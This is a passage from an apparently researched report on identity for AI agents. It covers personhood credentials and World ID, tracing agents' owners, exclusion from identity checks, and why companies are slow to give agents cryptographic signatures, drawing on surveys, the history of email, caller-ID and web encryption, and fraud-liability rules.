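| Selective disclosure, one reusable credential | The attributes she withholds | Where she uses it, unless a service reports back | Neither her identity nor her visits |
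| Selective disclosure, single-use copies | Withheld attributes and links between visits | Where she uses it, unless a service reports back | Nothing, if the issuer kept a record of the copies |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a pseudonym per service | Everything except the proven fact and her return visits | Where she uses it | Her identity and the links between services |

Even the last method protects only what the credential would have revealed. If the director gives two shops the same delivery address or card number, the shops can use it to identify her as the same customer.

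### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs to show that an account belongs to a real person without showing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The person has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services collude. For example, a state could issue a credential to everyone with a tax number. A forum could then allow one account per credential and keep out someone it had banned, without learning anyone's name.

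The limit applies to each issuer separately because Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers, so that no single issuer gains too much power. If a forum accepted five issuers, one person could open five accounts. But a spammer who wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from at least 2,000 people.

The proposal assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. The second assumption has looked weaker since Anthropic and OpenAI announced their discoveries in December 2026. An attacker who could forge an issuer's signature could create credentials for any number of nonexistent people. Unlinkability would make these credentials hard to find, because nobody could compare the pseudonyms with the issuer's list.

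Adler and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits. People may sell or lend their credentials. Replacing a lost credential has to be hard enough to stop one person from collecting several, but easy enough that honest people don't lose access. An issuer can create false credentials for its own use. A dishonest website can ask for a passport photograph by pretending it needs to recheck a credential. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, and readers might then dismiss their posts as the work of bots.

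Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected in 2025 that unlinkability does not protect people from coercion. A government or employer could demand a person's secret and use it to calculate her pseudonym at every service. He also argued that people often need several accounts to keep parts of their lives separate, which a strict limit of one would prevent. Having several issuers helps people keep separate accounts but does little to protect them from coercion.

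Critics can also point to a conflict of interest. Altman runs OpenAI, where some of the paper's writers worked, and he co-founded the company behind World. Adler and colleagues disclose the connection and say they do not endorse World or any other system.

### How far World has spread

World is the largest such scheme. It had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, and 17.9 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). About 1.1 million of those were in North America. The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* reports, using the foundation's figures, that by July more than 18 million people had verified themselves at an Orb, the device that scans the iris, and users had generated more than 475 million proofs since the launch. That is about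 26 proofs per verified person in three years, which means few people use World ID every day.

Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder are among the companies connecting World's identity system to their services. In October World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, credentials and checks on agents, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). The same month World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (EconoTimes, 2026). A World Foundation engineer told DefiLlama that later versions of the agent toolkit would also accept passports with readable chips (*World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*).

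Several governments have stopped World from operating. In November 2025 Thailand's data regulator banned it from collecting iris scans in exchange for cryptocurrency and ordered it to delete 1.2 million scans. *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (Smalley, 2025) lists earlier bans in Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and Kenya. Indonesia first suspended World because the local operator lacked the required registration, according to Biometric Update's *Indonesia suspends World, Kenya says delete biometric data*. Zero-knowledge proofs did not settle these disputes. They protect a person when she uses a credential, but Thailand objected to how World collected data at enrolment.

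### Who is at the keyboard

A personhood credential shows that a person once enrolled and that somebody can now use the key, but not who is typing. The director could verify an account on a dating site and then let her agent write every message.

Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, checks World's proof only when a session starts, and the session stays verified until it ends. This is by design, because the toolkit is meant to let an agent act with a human's backing. A site that requires a human to be present could ask for a fingerprint before every message, but the user could approve text that an agent wrote. The site could also look for accounts that are active at all hours, but this would stop working once agents paused at night.

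Personhood credentials are better at limiting how many accounts one person controls than at keeping AI out. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still use an AI to run a romance scam from a verified account, but they expect one profile to do less damage than hundreds.

### Tracing a harmful agent

If an agent cheats a supplier, the supplier needs someone to sue. Ramil and colleagues make the agent's owner easy to find by having her sign every delegation credential with her own decentralised identifier. In their example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a set period. If she uses the same identifier with all her trading partners, they can combine their records of her. A personhood credential prevents this, but leaves a victim without the name of anyone to sue.

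Some agents may have no owner to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives the person who started it. The paper compares this agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. If agents had stable addresses, a court could seize their funds in the same way. A supplier could also demand a deposit from an anonymous agent, but this would cover the supplier's losses only up to the amount deposited and would exclude people who couldn't afford it.

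Another compromise is to hide the owner's name unless a court orders its disclosure:

1. The issuer signs a credential containing the director's name.
2. When her agent places an order, her wallet encrypts the name with a tracing authority's public key. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name is the one the issuer signed.
3. The supplier checks the proof and stores the encrypted name, which it cannot read.
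4. If a court orders disclosure, the authority decrypts that record.

This protects the director from curious shops, but not from the tracing authority. Five bodies could each hold a share of the key, with any three needed to decrypt a name. If each had an independent 5% chance of abusing its share, the chance that at least three would do so is about 0.1%. That estimate would not hold if one government could give orders to all five, because their actions would no longer be independent. A later government could also open old records for as long as the key existed, so suppliers would have to delete the records once the time for complaints had passed.

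The United States tried a similar compromise in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority recover the keys. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could get round the recovery mechanism, and the plan failed. Zero-knowledge proofs can prevent some kinds of cheating that Clipper allowed, but they can't stop a criminal from using somebody else's credential. The court would then learn the name of another victim instead of the criminal's.

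Court-ordered tracing is easiest to defend for payments, because banks already know who their customers are and a court can order a bank to identify a customer without any new system. A forum can usually ban a pseudonym without tracing its owner. Requiring a traceable name for every request would create a much larger record of ordinary people's lives to deal with a small number of harmful agents.

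### Who is left out

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. They expect honest people to verify their agents, so unverified agents will start to look suspicious. But a refugee may have no credential because no issuer accepts her papers.

Online identity checks can fail for a large share of the people who use them. Britain's GOV.UK Verify confirmed people's identities online from sources such as passports and credit records. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that Verify worked for 48% of the people who tried it, while the government had forecast 90%. Among people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, only 38% could verify themselves online. The rest could still prove their identity in other ways, such as at a jobcentre, so these figures don't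 measure how many people lost benefits.

In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied a subsidised food programme in which the government introduced fingerprint checks against Aadhaar, the national identity system, in some areas before others. The checks alone did not reduce theft, but households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number received 10% less food by value. Later reforms used data from the checks to adjust how much grain shops received. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the benefits that legitimate households received.

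National averages can hide much larger gaps among some groups. A 2019 survey, *State of Aadhaar*, found that about 95% of Indian adults had an Aadhaar number, but only 70% of homeless people did. Credentials kept on a smartphone would also exclude people without one. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 90% of American adults had a smartphone, compared with 76% of those aged 65 and over.

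Much less data exists on disabled people who depend on helpers or agents. A blind customer may use an agent to read a bank's website and fill in its forms, so a rule that only humans may log in would shut her out. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes the law as unsettled on whether account holders may choose an agent to exercise rights they already have. A bank could exempt disabled customers from a ban on agents, but they would then have to disclose a disability to use their own accounts. Letting any customer use an authorised agent would avoid that disclosure.

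People who rely on a human helper often give the helper their password. A passkey that unlocks only with the owner's fingerprint prevents this, and can leave the owner without help. A delegation credential could instead let the helper pay the owner's bills up to €200 but not change the owner's address.

Other remedies keep an alternative available. EU law forbids services from disadvantaging people who do not use the digital wallet. According to Adler and colleagues, India's Supreme Court barred banks from making Aadhaar a condition of opening an account. An issuer can also let a trusted person vouch for someone without documents, but this option has to be practical to use. India offered it, yet by 2015 only about 0.03% of Aadhaar holders had enrolled that way.

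An office that cannot verify a claimant's credential could meet her in person, or pay a small amount at once while it checks her claim. These alternatives take staff time, but refusing everyone who fails the credential check would be worse. In a programme with 10 million recipients, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of them would cut off 100,000 people. Thieves will also try the alternatives if they are easier to fool than the credential check.

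## Obstacles to adoption

Many companies let their AI agents sign in with a shared key or an employee's account, although they could already give each agent its own key. Earlier moves to cryptographic signatures help explain the delay, because some became standard within a few years and others have barely spread in three decades.

### How companies identify their agents now

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. In January 2026 the respondents described how their organisations typically represent an agent's identity when it acts:

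| Identity the agent uses | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174%, so many organisations use several methods, and the figures don't show what share of agents uses each. The survey's best-known finding, that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, should be read with care because the 68% includes everyone who did not choose "very clearly". In addition, 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to the person or system that started it.

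Postman, which sells tools for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports that about four in ten had not worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity. Three in ten gave agents the same credentials as any other program, and about a third gave each agent its own identity. Only 9% had a process for retiring an agent.

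Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were more likely to give every agent its own identity, but they were also more likely to let agents share ordinary credentials (43.2%, compared with 23.0% of other companies). This is probably because they run many more agents. Executives and directors were also over-represented among respondents from these companies, and may not know what their engineers do from day to day.

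Other surveys found similar habits. In the *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) from Strata, an identity company, 44% of more than 285 professionals said their organisations used fixed API keys for agents, and 43% reported usernames and passwords. In Akeyless' *2026 AI Agent Identity Security Survey* (2026), every organisation used some persistent credentials, but that category included OAuth tokens and service accounts, so almost any company would qualify. Only 45% used short-lived credentials. Employees also share credentials on their own. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 16% of workers had given an AI tool login details or passwords.

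Like the other companies, Arkose Labs sells a remedy for the problem it measured, but it measured traffic instead of surveying people. According to *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate in the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. A website that admitted only verified agents would therefore have turned away nearly all of these sessions.

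### Signed email

People have been able to sign and encrypt email with PGP since 1991, but doing so meant creating a key pair, obtaining other people's public keys, and copying their private key to every device they used. In a 1999 experiment, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted messages with PGP. Four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted.

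Email signing and encryption remained rare even after the software improved. Researchers who examined 81.6 million emails from 27 years at a large university reported in 2022 that users had signed 2.8% of them and encrypted 0.06%. Even pairs of users who had exchanged certificates encrypted only 3.36% of their messages to each other, on average.

Email signatures spread much further when mail servers made them instead of users. A server can sign every outgoing message on behalf of its domain, and the sender never sees a key. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring this of bulk senders, and Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. These signatures identify only the domain, so they would not show that a particular manager wrote an email. But their spread suggests that people will use signatures if software manages the keys. An agent's software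 can easily manage the agent's keys, but the finance director who signs its delegation credential has to manage her own, like someone who signs their own email, unless her phone or digital wallet does it for her.

### Signed caller ID

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards under which American phone companies sign the number that a call comes from. Congress required it in a 2019 law meant to reduce robocalls (automated calls), and phone companies have been deploying it for roughly five years, according to Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*. The regulator's latest proposal, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), describes how it works:

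1. The caller's phone company signs the number along with a grade of A, B or C. An A means that the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
2. The signature travels with the call through any companies in between.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it.

Among customers of the software company TransNexus, 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, the highest share it had recorded and up from 38.0% eleven months earlier (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026; *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). Yet Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July, of which 2.13 billion were telemarketing or suspected scams, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). The total for the previous 12 months,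 48.7 billion, was the lowest since September 2022, but these figures don't show whether signing caused the decline.

Robocalls continue partly because the signature covers the number and not the purpose of the call. A fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get an A, the highest grade. Phone companies also grade their own customers, and some grade leniently. TransNexus found that the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of their calls. The grades still have some value, since robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of those with a C.

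STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, so old equipment leaves another gap. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reports that the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, while smaller carriers signed 17.5%. Robocallers can therefore use smaller carriers to avoid being identified.

A law can require companies to sign without ensuring that they are careful about what they sign. The FCC now proposes stricter conditions for each grade and wants to cut off companies that enable illegal calls. If lawmakers required agents to carry credentials, they would need similar powers over issuers from the start.

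### Website encryption

Website owners once had to buy a certificate, often for tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and install it by hand. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates to the public, with software that could install and renew them automatically. In 2017, Chrome began warning users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warnings to all unencrypted pages. According to Google, the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and was still in that range in October 2025.

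Chrome began warning users about every unencrypted page in 2018, when sites without encryption were unusual and their owners could add it for free. If it had done so in 2015, users would have seen a warning on most pages and learnt to ignore it. Shops could treat unsigned agents the same way, but only after signing becomes cheap and common, because at present they would be warning about nearly every agent.

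### Passkeys

Before passkeys, a person who wanted a key pair for signing in usually had to buy a security key, and few did. Apple and Google built passkeys into their phones' software from late 2022, so people could start using one without buying anything.

In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, published pooled data from large companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, and 36% had one. Smaller sites have probably made less progress. People adopted passkeys because they came with phones they already owned and immediately made signing in easier. In the pooled data, 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Agents' credentials don't yet offer an immediate benefit like this, and even with it, passkeys accounted for only 26% of sign-ins.

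### What holds companies back

Many old systems accept only a password or a fixed key. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* (2026) reports a survey by the training company SANS in which 92% of organisations did not change their machine credentials every 90 days, often because they feared that a change would break a service. A gateway in front of an old system can check an agent's signature and then sign in with the old password, but anyone who has that password and can reach the system directly can still get in.

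The relevant standards are unfinished. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than the number of projects suggests. For example, one IETF group lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, while Web Bot Auth identifies the software visiting a site. Competition is more obvious in delegation, where Hardt's AAuth and extensions to OAuth take different approaches.

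Combining the parts may be harder than choosing between them. Sapp warns in *AIMS* that the proposed agent identity system needs identity providers, attestation, token services and policy software to work together. Sapp co-founded Aembit, which sells help with this, but his list matches the draft. Companies have deployed agents without waiting for standards. At the Amsterdam conference, Caballero noticed that very large companies were committing fully while everyone agreed it was still early.

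**The first adopter gains little.** A supplier gains nothing from checking delegation credentials if no agents present them, and an agent's maker gains nothing from supporting them if no suppliers check. If 10% of agents carried a credential and 10% of suppliers could check it, only about 1% of orders would benefit, assuming that agents and suppliers meet at random. At 50% each, 25% of orders would benefit. A website that added encryption in 2016 did not have this problem, because every visitor's browser could already use it. A company that runs both the agent and the service it calls also avoids the problem.

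**Engineering time.** In Baron's survey, half of the respondents said authentication for a typical agent took at least a day of engineering work, and 27% said four days or more. At four days each, 20 agents would take one engineer 80 working days, or about four months. The question covered every method, including passwords, so the answers don't show how much extra work signatures require. A small firm may have no engineer, and will probably get signatures only when its bank or accounting software includes them.

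**Pressure on staff.** In an experiment published in 1966, a researcher phoned 22 nurses, posing as a doctor they didn't know, and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose marked on the bottle. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone, and he promised to sign the order when he arrived. Observers had to stop 21 of the nurses from giving the drug, which was actually harmless. In a similar test in 1977, with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, only 2 of 18 complied. A clerk who is told that the signature will follow is in much the same position, and is more likely to refuse if she can ask someone else.

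### The weakest channel sets the level of security

Suppose a bank receives 95% of its payment orders with signatures and 5% by telephone, where a clerk checks the caller's voice. A thief has a 0.01% chance of getting a false order past the signature check and a 10% chance of fooling the clerk. The thief can choose to telephone, so his chance of success is still 10%, the same as if the bank took every order by telephone. The average across all orders, about 0.5%, understates this risk.

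If pᵢ is a thief's chance of success through channel i, his best chance is:

**P = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)**

The formula does not include the share of honest customers who use each channel. The bank gains no protection against a thief who can choose any channel until it closes the telephone channel, strengthens it or limits what callers can do.

Attackers can also push a victim towards a weaker sign-in method. In August 2025 the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a fake sign-in page that made the victim's browser appear to Microsoft's service as one that did not support passkeys. The service then offered another method, which the attacker could intercept. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique.

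Websites had a similar problem, because an attacker could block the encrypted version of a page so that the browser loaded the unencrypted one. A site can now tell browsers to use only encrypted connections to it for a set period, such as a year. A bank could let a customer mark her account "signed orders only" in the same way. But if she then lost her phone, she would have to wait for a new key, so few banks could impose this on everyone.

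A limit on the weak channel is easier to live with:

| Channel | Thief's chance | Limit per order | Average take per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order | 0.01% | €50,000 | €5 |
| Telephone, same limit | 10% | €50,000 | €5,000 |
| Telephone, low limit | 10% | €500 | €50 |

A low limit on each telephone transaction cuts a thief's average take a hundredfold, but telephone fraud is still ten times as profitable as fraud against a cryptographic signature. Because the thief can call repeatedly, the bank also needs a monthly limit.

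The telephone fallback for customers who cannot use a cryptographic key becomes easier to guard as fewer honest people need it. At a bank with 10,000 orders a day, spending ten minutes on each of the 500 that arrive by telephone would take 83 hours of staff time. If only 50 arrived that way, it would take about eight hours, and the bank would then have time to call every customer back on a number it has on file.

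### Liability, contracts and insurance

American shops were slow to buy readers for chip cards until the card networks changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip reader, the shop or its bank generally bore the loss instead of the bank that issued the card. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by 76% between September 2015 and December 2018.

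Thieves moved to remote purchases, which did not use the chip. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, such as online purchases with stolen card numbers, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. A similar rule for agents could make a shop bear the loss if it accepted an unsigned order when the customer's agent could have signed it. The rule would also have to cover telephone and email orders, or thieves would use those instead.

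Britain has made banks bear more of the loss from fraud. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The rule does not require cryptographic signatures, but it gives both banks a reason to improve their checks. It does not cover large companies, so it would not have helped a victim like Fideuram.

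Large buyers can impose conditions through contracts. In November 2025 the US Defense Department began phasing cybersecurity requirements into its contracts, and suppliers that handle sensitive information must use multi-factor login, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Evidence about agents is limited. Okta's *Survey*, a February 2026 poll of 150 respondents, found that over-broad access was their second-highest security concern. Okta, which sells identity-provider services, advises software makers to let customers limit each agent through their own identity provider.

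Insurers can refuse to cover a careless company. In July 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor login. According to Travelers, the company used it only to protect its firewall. The next month, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Insurers could also ask whether each agent has its own key and a spending limit, but many companies could not answer accurately. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 professionals, in a study paid for by the security company Token, and found that 82% of organisations had agents they did not know about.

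Insurance can also keep older checks in place. Many policies cover impersonation fraud only if the company called a known number to confirm the request, so a company that wanted to replace the call with a cryptographic signature would first need its insurer to agree.

### A plausible order of change

Signatures will probably spread first where one organisation controls both ends of a request, and last where nobody can require them.

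| Type of decision | What favours or delays the change | What is likely to remain beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs calling each other inside a company | The company controls both sides | Old systems behind a gateway |
| Staff sign-ins and large internal payments | The employer can issue keys and ban approval by voice | Slow, supervised recovery of lost keys |
| Card purchases by agents | A few networks and platforms supply the software and allocate losses | A person paying at an ordinary checkout |
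| Customers' requests to banks and public offices | Phones and wallets can hold the keys, but some people have neither | Branch visits and limited telephone service |
| Orders between unrelated firms | Thousands of suppliers need compatible software | Email, with a call to a number on file |
| Calls between people who know each other | Nobody can require a signature | Recognition and code words |

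A large theft through an agent, or a rule that made relying parties pay for accepting unsigned orders, could make the changes in the later rows happen sooner. The weaknesses that AI companies found in current cryptography could speed up those changes or delay them. Companies now have to replace keys and some hardware, and could give their agents separate identities at the same time. But the same engineers would have to do both jobs, and any with a deadline for replacing algorithms may leave the agents on shared keys until they have met it.
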